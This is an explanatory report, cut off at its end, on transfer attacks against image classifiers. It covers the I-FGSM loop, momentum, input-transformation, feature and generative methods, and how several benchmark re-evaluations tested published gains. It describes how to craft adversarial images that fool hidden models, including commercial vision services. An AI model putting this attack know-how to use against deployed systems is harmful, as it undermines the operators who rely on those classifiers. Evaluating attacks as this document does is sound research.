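# Unified re-evaluations of transfer attacks on image classifiers, and which claimed gains survived

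## What is a transfer attack, and what do the different families of methods change?

In this report, an adversarial example is a photograph with small changes that make a machine-learning model misclassify it, though a person sees nothing wrong. Attackers usually find these changes by following the model's gradients, which requires full ("white-box") access to the model. A transfer attack doesn't need that access to its target. The attacker crafts the image on a surrogate model (also called a "substitute model") that they do have access to, then submits it to the victim model, whose weights and architecture they cannot see. This works because networks trained separately on the same task share some of their mistakes. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that a relatively large fraction of the adversarial examples made for one network also fooled networks trained with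 different settings, and even networks trained on entirely separate images.

A transfer attack sends the victim only the finished image, so the victim's operator has no series of suspicious queries to notice. Other attacks on hidden models send trial images and learn from the victim's answers. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested transfer attacks on Clarifai.com, a commercial image-recognition service, without knowing anything about its models or training data. Most of their untargeted images fooled it. Most later experiments make the attack easier because the surrogate and victim are trained on the same data, usually ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

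In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) collected more than one hundred methods for making adversarial images transfer better. Nearly all of them modify the same short procedure, and understanding it makes the disputes over which methods help easier to follow.

### The attacker's goal and the budget

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ is its correct label and $x'$ is the adversarial image. An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim gives $x'$ any label other than $y$. A targeted attack succeeds only if the victim gives $x'$ a wrong label $t$ that the attacker chose beforehand.

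On ImageNet, which contains many dog breeds, an untargeted attack succeeds even if it only changes the predicted label from one breed of sled dog to another. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, found such errors uninteresting and added a version that aims at the class the model considers least likely. Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer. When Liu and colleagues crafted targeted images on a single surrogate, no other network gave the chosen label to more than 4% of them. Most of the literature is about untargeted attacks.

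Either way the attacker has to keep the change small. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ usually caps the change to each colour value of each pixel:

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16/255 lets each one move up or down by at most 16 levels. The cap is a proxy for whether a person would notice the change. Kurakin and colleagues kept to 16 or less in most of their experiments because people see such changes as slight noise, if they see them at all.

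### The basic attack, step by step

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$. Kurakin and colleagues repeated it in small steps, and later methods modify this iterative version, now usually called I-FGSM.

One pass through the loop goes as follows. The attacker feeds the current image $x_k$ to the surrogate $f$ and computes the loss $L$, normally the cross-entropy, which for a single label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. If the surrogate is 90% sure of the right answer the loss is about 0.1, and at 1% it is about 4.6, so a higher loss means a more mistaken model. Backpropagation then gives the gradient of this loss with respect to the pixels. (Training uses the same computation to adjust the weights; here the weights stay fixed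 and the image changes.) The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry, moves every colour value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction, and clips the result:

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_k + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_k),y)\big)\big\},\qquad x_0 = x$$

Clipping keeps every pixel value within $\varepsilon$ of the original and between 0 and 255. Wang and colleagues use ten iterations with a step of 1.6/255 and a budget of 16/255, so ten steps in the same direction reach the limit exactly. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with the chosen wrong label $t$ and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which makes that label more likely. Neither version of the formula uses the victim model.

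This example uses a three-pixel image with values 100, 150 and 250, a budget of 16 and a step of 10. The gradients are made up, and the step is larger than one would use in practice so that the clipping is visible.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| Gradient at the original | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| After a step of 10 | 110 | 140 | 260 |
| After clipping | 110 | 140 | 255 |
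| Gradient at the new image | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| After a second step of 10 | 120 | 150 | 265 |
| After clipping | 116 | 150 | 255 |

The first pixel's gradient is twice as large as the second's, but both pixels move by 10 because the attack uses only the gradient's sign. In the second step, the first pixel reaches the budget limit (100 + 16), while the third is already at the top of the colour range. The second pixel goes down and then returns to its starting value, because its gradient changed sign after the first step altered the image. A single FGSM step of 16 would have produced 116, 134 and 255, which differs from this result only in the second pixel.

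### Why the result overfits the surrogate

Bringing the middle pixel back was the right correction on the surrogate. It also helps against the victim only if the victim's loss bends in the same place, which the attacker cannot check. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and I-FGSM revises all of them at every iteration to suit the surrogate.

Wang and colleagues measured this drawback in 2026. They crafted adversarial images on ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network (a type that slides small filters across the image), and measured the attack success rate, the share of adversarial images that a model misclassifies. VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 are also convolutional networks, while ViT and Swin are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and relate the patches to one another.

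| Model under attack | FGSM, one step | I-FGSM, ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | 49.2% | 99.6% |
| VGG-16 | 54.6% | 36.5% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 48.2% | 33.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 32.8% | 17.7% |
| ViT | 11.9% | 7.5% |
| Swin | 19.4% | 15.7% |

I-FGSM fools the surrogate almost every time, VGG-16 about a third of the time, and ViT rarely. The cruder single-step attack does far worse on the surrogate but better on each of these victims. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) recommended single-step attacks against hidden models because of this same pattern.

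In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) introduced the terms the field still uses. They argued that FGSM "underfits" the surrogate because it assumes the loss is linear, which is not true over a large step, and that I-FGSM "overfits" because it climbs greedily into a poor local maximum of the surrogate's loss. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, made the analogy with training a network explicit. The adversarial image corresponds to the weights, the surrogate to the training data and the victims to the test data. Taken literally, an attack on a single surrogate fits 150,528 parameters to one training example, so we should expect it to overfit.

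Liu and colleagues compared five ImageNet networks and found that, for most images, the gradients of different networks were nearly at right angles to one another, so you can infer little about one network's steepest direction from another's. But their decision boundaries, where the predicted label changes, lined up well, which partly explains why attacks transfer. For one photograph, they also drew the region that each network labelled correctly on a flat slice through the space of images. VGG-16's region had a small hole that the other networks' regions lacked. An adversarial image in such a hole fools only VGG-16, and a careful optimizer is good at finding these holes. A single slice for one photograph illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common the holes are.

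*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) gives a more formal argument. It concerns "interactions", roughly how much the effect of changing one part of the image depends on changes made elsewhere. The paper proves that multi-step attacks produce larger interactions than single-step ones when the total step length is equal, and earlier work had linked larger interactions to poorer transfer. The proof covers an idealized attack that takes infinitely many tiny steps along the raw gradient, whereas I-FGSM, the attack people use in practice, takes a few steps along the gradient's sign. The result therefore supports the overfitting account but doesn't quite settle it for I-FGSM.

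Going back to a single step doesn't help much, because FGSM fails on half the images even against the surrogate. The goal is an attack that keeps iterating without overfitting to the surrogate.

### Which part of the loop each family changes

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of attacks on models whose internals are hidden, divides the I-FGSM loop into four blocks: transforming the input, calculating the gradient, turning it into an update direction, and taking the step. Most methods replace only one block. The formulas below mostly follow *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the re-evaluation known as TransferAttackEval.

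**The gradient update.** These methods still compute the surrogate's gradient but don't follow it blindly. The standard example is the momentum of Dong and colleagues, which keeps a running total of past gradients and steps along the sign of the total:

$$g_{k+1} = \mu\, g_k + \frac{\nabla_x L(f(x_k),y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f(x_k),y)\|_1}$$

The division puts gradients from different iterations on the same scale, and with $\mu = 0$ the method reduces to I-FGSM. In the three-pixel example with $\mu = 1$, the middle pixel's total after two steps is −0.27 + 0.13 = −0.14, so the pixel keeps going down until it reaches 134, the lowest value the budget allows. Without momentum, the second step would have moved the pixel up, because the latest gradient is positive. If the gradient stayed positive for several more iterations, the total would become positive and the pixel would go up.

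**The input.** Here the attacker alters the image before the surrogate sees it, often at random and afresh in each iteration, and takes the gradient through the alteration $T$:

$$g_k = \nabla_x L\big(f(T(x_k)),y\big)$$

$T$ may resize and pad the image, shift it, darken it or mix in a little of another picture. The perturbation then has to work on many versions of the image, so it can rely less on exact pixel positions or values. Lin and colleagues see this as a way to get more surrogates with little extra work, because $f$ with $T$ in front of it is a slightly different model. That interpretation holds only if $T$ roughly preserves the loss. They checked this for their own transformation, which multiplies all pixel values by a constant, and found that the losses of four networks were nearly flat for factors between 0.1 and 1.3.

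**The loss.** A network's last layer deals in class scores, which tend to be specific to that model, while its middle layers respond to more generic features such as textures and parts of objects. Feature attacks therefore drop the cross-entropy and push the image's internal representation away from the original's. With $f_l$ for the output of layer $l$ and $d$ for some measure of difference:

$$g_k = \nabla_x\, d\big(f_l(x_k), f_l(x)\big)$$

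A plain distance of this kind is zero at the starting image and has no useful gradient there, so an implementation needs a random start or some other initial perturbation. Later methods in this family also weight the features by their importance to the model's decision.

**The surrogate.** The loop stays as it is and the attacker swaps $f$ for a refined version $\tilde f$:

$$g_k = \nabla_x L\big(\tilde f(x_k),y\big)$$

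Some methods refine the surrogate with extra training, a smoother activation function, or a change to how gradients flow backwards through the network. In each case, the hope is that a smoother surrogate has fewer quirks for the attack to exploit. A related approach attacks several surrogates at once, for instance by averaging their class scores, $\sum_j w_j f_j(x_k)$, before computing the loss. Liu and colleagues introduced such ensembles, reasoning that an image that fools several models is more likely to fool another.

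**The whole loop.** Generative attacks do away with iteration at the moment of attack. The attacker trains a network $G$ in advance, on other images, to produce outputs that a fixed surrogate misclassifies. A new photograph then needs one pass through $G$ and a clip:

$$x' = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(G(x)\big)$$

The cost moves from the individual image to the training, which also needs additional data.

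The first four families change different parts of the loop, so one attack can combine several of them and is named after the methods it combines. SI-NI-TI-DIM, the strongest attack in the paper by Lin and colleagues, adds scaled copies (SI), a look-ahead variant of momentum (NI), shifting (TI), and random resizing with padding (DIM) to I-FGSM.

### One method, three families

The borders between families are less firm than the formulas suggest. Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, proposed a method that samples 20 noisy copies of the current image, averages their gradients and subtracts the gradient of the image itself. The difference, which they call the gradient variance $V$, corrects the gradient in the next iteration:

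$$V(x_k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_x L\big(f(x_k + r_i),y\big) - \nabla_x L\big(f(x_k),y\big)$$

Here $r_i$ is random noise and $N = 20$. Wang and He present the method as a better optimizer, and both BlackboxBench and the 2026 benchmark of Wang and colleagues classify it that way, alongside momentum. TransferAttackEval classifies it as input augmentation, with noise as the transformation. The algebra partly supports this. Adding $V(x_k)$ to the gradient at the same image $x_k$ would cancel the second term and leave the average gradient over 20 noisy copies, which is input augmentation. The method differs only in adding $V(x_k)$ one iteration later.

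*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the benchmark TA-Bench, classifies variance tuning in a third way. It groups variance tuning with feature losses and modified backward passes under "gradient computation", and puts optimizers and input transformations together in another group. It also uses the random noise from variance tuning as a separate input transformation, so parts of the method fall in both groups.

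An attack's family label matters because TransferAttackEval and the 2026 benchmark compare attacks mainly within a family. One groups variance tuning with momentum and its descendants, while the other groups it with random resizing and padding.

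## Why were the published gains not comparable, and how did the re-evaluations change the test?

A paper that introduces a transfer attack nearly always has a table in which the new attack beats older ones. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Image Examples* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of TransferAttackEval, examined how the papers behind 23 attacks made these comparisons. The median paper considered four attacks, and none considered more than 11. Half of the papers had a more basic problem. They added the new attack to an old one and showed that the pair beat the old one alone, rather than testing the new attack against the old one directly. Zhao and colleagues call this "New+Old vs. Old".

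Translation (TI) and random resizing with padding (DI), for example, both transform the input, and DI came first. The TI paper combined the two but never compared TI alone with DI, so readers couldn't tell which one to use. If the combination beats DI, TI adds something, but a second randomly resized copy of the image might have added just as much. Comparing a combination with the older method alone makes more sense when the two methods come from different families, because attackers do combine such methods in practice.

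Wang and colleagues point out that several papers on input transformations also chose gradient-update attacks as baselines, although these usually transfer less well. Such a paper can report a large gain without testing any competing transformation.

### Counting gradient evaluations

A comparison also has to give both sides the same resources. Nearly all the work in an iterative attack goes into backward passes through the surrogate, so the number of gradient evaluations per image is a reasonable measure of cost:

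$$\text{cost} = T \times N \times K$$

$T$ is the number of iterations, $N$ the number of gradients per iteration on each surrogate, and $K$ the number of surrogates. A ten-iteration momentum attack on one surrogate needs 10 gradient evaluations. An attack that averages 20 noisy neighbours in every iteration needs about 200. (Variance tuning needs the gradient of the image itself as well, so the exact figure is 210.) The re-evaluations differ just as widely in what they spend:

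| Attack and setting | Iterations | Gradients per iteration | Gradient evaluations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Momentum, usual setting | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Variance tuning, usual setting | 10 | about 20 | about 200 |
| Input transformations in TransferAttackEval | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| Strong back-end in TA-Bench | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Variance tuning in TA-Bench | 100 | about 20 | about 2,000 |

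Some methods compute many gradients before the first iteration. The feature importance-aware attack (FIA) averages gradients over 30 randomly masked copies of the original image to find out which internal features matter, and then computes one gradient per iteration, so ten iterations take about 40 gradient evaluations. Generative attacks need no gradient evaluations once the generator has been trained.

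In the papers on variance tuning (VT), scaling (SI) and Admix (which mixes in a little of another photograph), the new method used several copies of each input, while the older DI and TI used only one. Zhao and colleagues found that more copies improved all five methods, so part of the reported gain came from extra computation that DI and TI could also have used. Giving every method the same number of copies was enough to put DI back ahead of VT.

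Running the attack that uses fewer gradients per iteration for longer doesn't make the comparison fair. Momentum attacks and their look-ahead variants transfer best within about ten iterations, and their transfer can get worse after that, so a momentum attack given 200 gradients has to average several per iteration instead of running for 200 iterations. Li and colleagues used such averaging to build controls for VT and two similar methods. Each control applies the same kind of random change to the input and makes the same number of backward passes per iteration as the full method, but leaves out the idea that the original paper credited for the gain. If the full method can't beat its control, the gain probably came from the averaging.

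In *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, which covers query and transfer attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) argue that evaluations should include the time an attack takes on the attacker's own machine, since some attacks succeed much more often if they can run longer. They also sort attacks by what the attacker knows: whether they can query the victim model, how detailed its answers are, and how much related data they have. When they gave a weaker baseline the surrogate models that its threat model allowed, the result overturned a published state-of-the-art claim. The transfer benchmarks keep most of this knowledge fixed, usually giving the attacker a surrogate trained on the victim's own dataset and no queries, but they are less consistent about running time.

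### Iterations, back-ends and victims

Many of the original papers ran every attack for the same small number of iterations, which favours methods that converge quickly. Zhao and colleagues plotted success against the number of iterations and found that momentum methods had converged by the tenth, while attacks from the other iterative families were still improving. They recommend publishing the whole curve.

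Many papers also tested their new component on a weak optimization back-end, the base procedure to which the component is added. They used plain I-FGSM or I-FGSM with momentum long after better combinations were available. Li and colleagues object that a component can look valuable on a weak base because it supplies something, such as randomness, that a standard transformation would also supply. An attacker who already uses the transformation then gains little from the component, but results on I-FGSM don't reveal this.

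Papers often tested attacks on only a few closely related victims, commonly ResNets, VGG networks and Inception models, which are all older convolutional networks. Li and colleagues report that restricting their own benchmark to such models would have changed its conclusions. Many papers also fed the adversarial image straight into the victim, or only resized it to fit. A deployed classifier typically resizes and crops its input first, which disturbs the perturbation. When Li and colleagues restored each victim's standard processing, average accuracy on I-FGSM images made with ResNet-50 rose from 86.16% to 87.79%. The attack's success rate therefore fell from 13.84% to 12.21%, a drop of about one-eighth.

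None of the 23 original papers included statistical analysis. Zhao and colleagues ran each attack five times on 1,000 images. Sixteen attacks gave identical results because they involve no randomness, and for the other seven the standard deviation was between 0.1 and 1.3 percentage points. A reported gain of one point over a randomized attack could therefore be due to chance.

These repeats measure the randomness in the attack but not the variation from the choice of images. For a success rate near 50%, sampling error alone gives a 95% margin of about 3.1 points with 1,000 images and 1.4 points with 5,000. The difference between two attacks is usually more precise because both are tested on the same images. Zheng and colleagues checked the choice of images for BlackboxBench by drawing five different sets of 1,000, one image per class, and concluded that such a set reliably reflects an attack's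 performance.

### Equal budgets, unequal perturbations

Nearly every paper caps the perturbation at the same $\varepsilon$ for all attacks and then treats the resulting perturbations as equally visible. But the cap only limits how much each colour value can change. One attack may change almost every value by the full $\varepsilon$ while another changes many of them by much less.

Zhao and colleagues measured this with five image-quality metrics. One of them, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, falls as the mean squared change to the image grows. At a budget of 16/255, it was 28.1 decibels for PGD (projected gradient descent, their name for the plain iterative baseline), 24.9 for momentum and 24.2 for the Cross-Domain Attack (CDA), a generative method. If the brightest value is 255, these correspond to typical changes of roughly 10, 15 and 16 levels. So CDA changes practically every pixel by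 close to the full 16 levels allowed, and momentum changes them by only slightly less. Accumulated gradients tend to push a pixel to the limit, as in the three-pixel example earlier.

Almost all of the 23 transfer attacks were more visible than PGD by these metrics. Ten graduate students judged 3,000 pairs of adversarial images and rated the generative attacks worst for visual quality. Some of the gain in transfer comes from larger perturbations, but I think the usual comparisons still have some value, since an attacker limited only by $\varepsilon$ can use all of it.

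### The re-evaluations

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2020) introduced ARES, the earliest of the benchmarks discussed here, and tested 15 attacks against 16 defended models. Only four of the attacks were used as transfer attacks: FGSM, I-FGSM, momentum and DI. ARES was designed to compare defences, and it provides little evidence about the dozens of transfer attacks that came later. Its successor, *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023), extended the comparison to 55 ImageNet models and again focused on the models. *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAA-Bench, which was built specifically for transfer attacks but includes only ten of them.

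Most of the evidence comes from four larger benchmarks. The table lists their ImageNet protocols for transfer attacks, with a dash for any setting left out of this comparison.

| | TransferAttackEval | TA-Bench | BlackboxBench | TransferAttack benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer attacks | 23 | More than 30 | 30 | More than 100 |
| Surrogates | ResNet-50 for the main results | Ten, each in turn | Five | ResNet-50 for most families |
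| Victims | Three convolutional networks, one ViT, 11 defences | The nine other models, then 15 new ones | 14 normally trained, three adversarially trained | Eight undefended models, including the surrogate, and five defences |
| Images | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Budget $\varepsilon$ | 16/255, repeated at 8/255 | 8/255 | – | 16/255 |
| Iterations | 10 for gradient-update methods, 50 for other iterative ones | 100 | – | 10 untargeted, 300 targeted |
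| Input copies | Five for every input transformation | One, or as many as the method's control | – | Depends on the method |
| Tuning | Shared settings within each family | Each method tuned on 500 separate images | – | Fixed settings for each method |
| Measure | Success rate, victim by victim | Average victim accuracy | Average success rate | Average success rate |

**TransferAttackEval** tests each attack's core technique alone. Many methods came with momentum or DI built in, so Zhao and colleagues removed these extras. They then compared attacks within each family under shared settings. For example, four of the five feature attacks target the same middle layer of the network, and the fifth uses every layer. The protocol dates from 2022. The September 2025 revision has 11 defences, two more than the early versions: PubDef, which was designed against transfer attacks, and Google Cloud Vision,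 a commercial service whose architecture and training data the attacker doesn't know. The researchers could afford to test only 100 images per attack on Google's service, which leaves a margin of error of up to ten points either way.

**TA-Bench** tests whether a method still improves an attack that is already good. Li and colleagues first searched for a strong combination of standard parts, then added the other methods to it where they could. They also varied the surrogate far more than the other benchmarks did, using five convolutional networks, four vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, a network with neither convolutions nor attention. The budget of 8/255 makes the task harder, but 100 iterations are plenty, because an attack with a step of 1/255 can reach the limit in eight steps and use the other 92 to improve the perturbation.

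**BlackboxBench** covers the broadest range of attack settings. Zheng and colleagues ran targeted and untargeted transfer attacks on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (a set of small images in ten classes), with separate tests that capped the change to each colour value and the total size of the change. They ran 13,332 evaluations in total. They also combined 15 of the attacks in 98 pairs to test how well methods work together without using one fixed back-end.

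The TransferAttack benchmark, from February 2026, is the most recent re-evaluation and covers the most methods. Wang and colleagues added most methods to a ten-iteration momentum attack and compared them within families. Methods that average many gradients keep that advantage, so neighbouring rows in the tables can differ in computation by a factor of 20. The benchmark is therefore good for finding methods that lose to an older method using less computation, but less informative when a method that uses more computation wins.

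Success rates from different benchmarks aren't comparable, even when the settings look the same. Zhao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both ran a momentum attack on ResNet-50 for ten iterations with a budget of 16/255. Against Inception-v3, Zhao and colleagues measured a success rate of 55.8%, while Wang and colleagues measured 37.4%. They used different images and gave Inception-v3 inputs of different sizes (299 pixels across versus 224), and the model weights may have differed too. The 18-point gap is larger than many of the claimed improvements over momentum. The budget matters about as much. In TransferAttackEval, halving it to 8/255 lowered the same attack's success rate from 55.8% to 39.4%.

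TransferAttackEval and TA-Bench also test different things. A method can outperform others when it runs alone but add nothing to a strong attack that already includes a component with the same effect. Zhao and colleagues combined attacks with either DI or momentum and found that the rankings within each family stayed largely the same, which suggests that small combinations don't change them much. But several rankings did change in TA-Bench, where the base attack includes five added components at once.

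### How TA-Bench chose its strong back-end

Li and colleagues picked their back-end by grid search, trying out combinations of standard input transformations and optimizers under a few rules. Only one of the three momentum variants could be active at a time. An attack could start from the original image or from a random point near it, but not both. Admix was always combined with scaling, because the original method includes it. They ran each combination from each of the ten surrogates against the other nine models, and ranked the combinations by the victims' average accuracy.

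The winner was UN-DP-DI²-TI-PI-FGSM. The name lists its parts:

- **UN** adds uniform random noise to the image, as variance tuning does.
- **DP** drops random patches of the perturbation, so the attack can't depend on every part of it surviving. It comes from a method called IR, which tries to reduce the interactions described in the previous section.
- **DI²** is the random resizing and padding that other papers call DI.
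- **TI** shifts the image. The original authors approximated this by blurring the gradient, but Li and colleagues shifted the input itself because it worked better.
- **PI** is a form of momentum that looks ahead. Before computing a gradient, the attack moves the image a little way along the previous iteration's gradient.
- **FGSM** here means the usual iterative loop of sign steps and clipping.

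If $T_k$ stands for the four random transformations as drawn in iteration $k$, the accumulated gradient is roughly

$$g_k = \mu\, g_{k-1} + \nabla_x L\big(f(T_k(x_k + \alpha\,\hat g_{k-1})),\,y\big)$$

where $\hat g_{k-1}$ is the gradient from the previous iteration alone. The attack then steps along the sign of $g_k$. (In the 2026 TransferAttack tables, "PI-FGSM" refers to a different, patch-wise method.)

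The back-end transforms only one copy of the image in each iteration, so it needs no more gradients than I-FGSM with the same number of steps. Even so, it lowered the victims' average accuracy from 91.58% to 42.42%, a bigger effect than any added method had on I-FGSM. With each of the ten surrogates, the back-end alone lowered accuracy more than I-FGSM combined with any of the feature, gradient or surrogate-training methods in the main comparison. Many papers had proposed competing improvements to a base attack that could have been strengthened far more, with almost no extra computation, by using parts that were already published.

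The exact choice of parts matters less than the name suggests. Replacing PI with the older look-ahead variant gave 42.45%, and ordinary momentum gave 42.46%. A difference of 0.04 points is two images in 5,000. More transformations usually helped, but adding scaling made the winning attack slightly weaker, at 43.12%, and adding Admix took it to 44.11%. Li and colleagues suspect that scaling or mixing an image that already has dropped patches distorts it too much for the surrogate to process it like a normal photograph. They kept every part at its default settings because tuning all the combinations would have taken too much computation, so a better back-end may well exist.

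Li and colleagues then added other published methods to this base. Those methods have their own settings, such as which layer to attack, and values chosen for I-FGSM might not suit the new base. The researchers therefore retuned each method for each surrogate, using 500 images separate from the 5,000 test images, so that the added methods wouldn't lose merely because of bad settings. If anything, the tuning favours them, because it used the same victim models as the main test, which a real attacker couldn't do.

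To check for this, Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on 15 victims that had not been used in the tuning. The back-end was less effective against these victims, whose average accuracy under attack was 52.65%, compared with 42.42% for the original victims. Their overall conclusions stayed the same, except that a different combination of method and surrogate performed best.

### What the averages contain

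TA-Bench reports accuracy instead of success. For a surrogate $s$ and the set $V_s$ of nine other models, the average victim accuracy is

$$\mathrm{AA}(s) = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{v\in V_s} \mathrm{Acc}(v;\,s)$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}(v;\,s)$ is the accuracy of victim $v$ on images crafted with $s$. Averaging this again over the ten surrogates gives the figure used for the grid search:

$$\mathrm{AAA} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{s} \mathrm{AA}(s)$$

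All ten models classify the original test images correctly, so an accuracy of 42.42% corresponds to a success rate of 57.58%. Li and colleagues also report the best and worst surrogate for each attack. For the strong back-end, the best is ViT-B, with an average accuracy of 32.74%, and the worst is Inception-v3, with 58.62%. An attacker using this back-end gains far more by choosing the right surrogate than by choosing among the momentum variants, which can't be seen when only one surrogate is tested.

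Success rates on defended models need more careful interpretation because these models can misclassify images that haven't been attacked. Zhao and colleagues selected images that four undefended networks classify correctly, but one adversarially trained model (a model that learned from adversarial images) still misclassified 22.2% of them without any attack. PGD's success rate against this model was 22.1%, so the attack achieved essentially nothing.

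The success rate has the opposite problem near the top of the scale, where strong attacks bunch together just below 100%. In *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, the first version of TransferAttackEval, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also recorded the correct label's position in the victim's ranking of 1,000 classes. Against DenseNet-121, DI succeeded on 99.0% of images and the Intrinsic Adversarial Attack, which modifies the surrogate, on 99.5%. But DI pushed the correct label down to position 118 on average, compared with 714 for the Intrinsic Adversarial Attack.

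TransferAttackEval reports its main results separately for each target model, while BlackboxBench averages the success rate over all its targets. Wang and colleagues average over 13 models in the TransferAttack benchmark, but in most of their tables one of the 13 is ResNet-50, the surrogate they used to craft the images. Success on ResNet-50 therefore doesn't measure transfer, but it raises the average. Momentum scores 99.9% on ResNet-50 and averages 38.3% over all 13 models, compared with 33.1% over the other 12.

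If every attack fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, about 100% of the time, including it would raise all the averages and slightly shrink the gaps between them without changing their order. But FGSM, unlike the others, fools it only about half the time. The right-hand column below excludes ResNet-50.

| Attack | Published average, 13 models | Average without the surrogate, 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 30.3% | 28.7% |
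| I-FGSM | 27.7% | 21.7% |
| I-FGS²M, which replaces the plain sign with graded steps | 31.4% | 25.7% |
| VA-I-FGSM, which uses larger steps and gradients from other classes | 32.3% | 26.7% |
| Momentum | 38.3% | 33.1% |

I-FGS²M and VA-I-FGSM are published improvements on I-FGSM. Both also beat FGSM, the single-step attack from 2014, in the average over all 13 models, but they lose to it when the surrogate is excluded from the average. Momentum beats FGSM in both averages.

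The distortion grows when the attacker uses several surrogates. Wang and colleagues tested ensemble attacks by crafting images on four of the 13 models at once. The basic ensemble attack, which averages the models' predictions, has a published average of 66.8% across all 13 models, but it averages 52.2% on the nine outside the ensemble.

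## Did momentum, look-ahead and gradient averaging keep their gains?

Momentum is the oldest improvement to I-FGSM and one of those that add the least computation, since it reuses gradients the attack has already computed. Its advantage survived in the 2026 benchmark, where Wang and colleagues measured an average success rate of 38.3% for momentum and 27.7% for I-FGSM. The gap is slightly wider when the surrogate is excluded from the average. Dozens of other optimizers followed momentum, and the ones that transfer best compute far more gradients per image. This makes it harder to tell how much of their gain comes from their ideas and how much from the extra computation.

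### Looking back and looking ahead

Three optimizers need only one gradient per iteration. With $\nabla L(x)$ as shorthand for the surrogate's gradient at image $x$, and leaving out the normalization, their running totals are:

$$\text{MI:}\quad g_k = \mu\, g_{k-1} + \nabla L(x_k)$$

$$\text{NI:}\quad g_k = \mu\, g_{k-1} + \nabla L(x_k + \alpha\, g_{k-1})$$

$$\text{PI:}\quad g_k = \mu\, g_{k-1} + \nabla L(x_k + \alpha\, \hat g_{k-1})$$

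Each attack then steps along the sign of $g_k$. MI uses ordinary momentum. NI, the Nesterov variant, first moves the image along the accumulated momentum and computes the gradient there, so that it can correct the update direction early. PI-FGSM also looks ahead, but only along the previous iteration's gradient $\hat g_{k-1}$.

NI and PI use the same look-ahead point in the second iteration, when the running total contains a single gradient. After that, the points diverge. With $\mu = 1$ and gradients that mostly point the same way, NI's total is about nine times as long as a single gradient by the tenth iteration, so its look-ahead is about nine times as far as PI's. This seems too far, because Zhao and colleagues varied the number of past gradients in the look-ahead from one (PI) to 100 (NI) and found that transfer got worse as the number rose.

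In their main comparison, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ten iterations and a budget of 16/255, both look-ahead methods beat momentum on the convolutional victims:

| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (plain iterative baseline) | 79.6% | 72.7% | 43.6% | 21.2% |
| MI | 85.7% | 78.1% | 55.8% | 31.4% |
| NI | 87.2% | 82.7% | 60.4% | 31.1% |
| PI | 92.1% | 87.7% | 66.0% | 33.3% |

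Momentum owes some of its gain to larger perturbations, but size doesn't explain PI's lead over momentum, because PI changes the image less. PI's peak signal-to-noise ratio is 26.0 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 13 levels, compared with 15 for momentum and 10 for PGD.

In TA-Bench, look-ahead did not improve on momentum. When Li and colleagues ran the optimizers without input transformations, momentum lowered the average victim accuracy from 91.58% to 87.64%. PI also reached 87.64%, and NI did slightly worse at 87.79%. The two benchmarks differ in budget, number of iterations and treatment of the victims' inputs, and neither varied these one at a time, so it isn't clear why look-ahead helped in only one of them.

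In TA-Bench's strong back-end, the choice among momentum, look-ahead and gradient averaging changes the victims' accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points (42.42% to 42.46%). This may be because the back-end transforms the image differently in every iteration, so the running total of gradients already averages over many altered versions, and a small look-ahead adds only one more.

Momentum still helped there. The weakest of the ten best combinations that Li and colleagues list left an accuracy of 43.37%. The same back-end without momentum isn't on that list, so dropping momentum weakened the attack by at least 0.9 points.

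The advantage nearly vanished when Li and colleagues repeated the search with a cap on the total (Euclidean) size of the perturbation instead of the change to each colour value. The victims' accuracy was 92.31% under I-FGSM alone and 92.34% with momentum. In the back-end, adding momentum lowered accuracy from 56.09% to 55.76%, and PI lowered it to 55.61%. This fits the idea that momentum helps partly by pushing more pixels to the per-pixel limit. A cap on total size removes that benefit, because a larger change to one pixel leaves less for the others.

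### More iterations can make the attack worse

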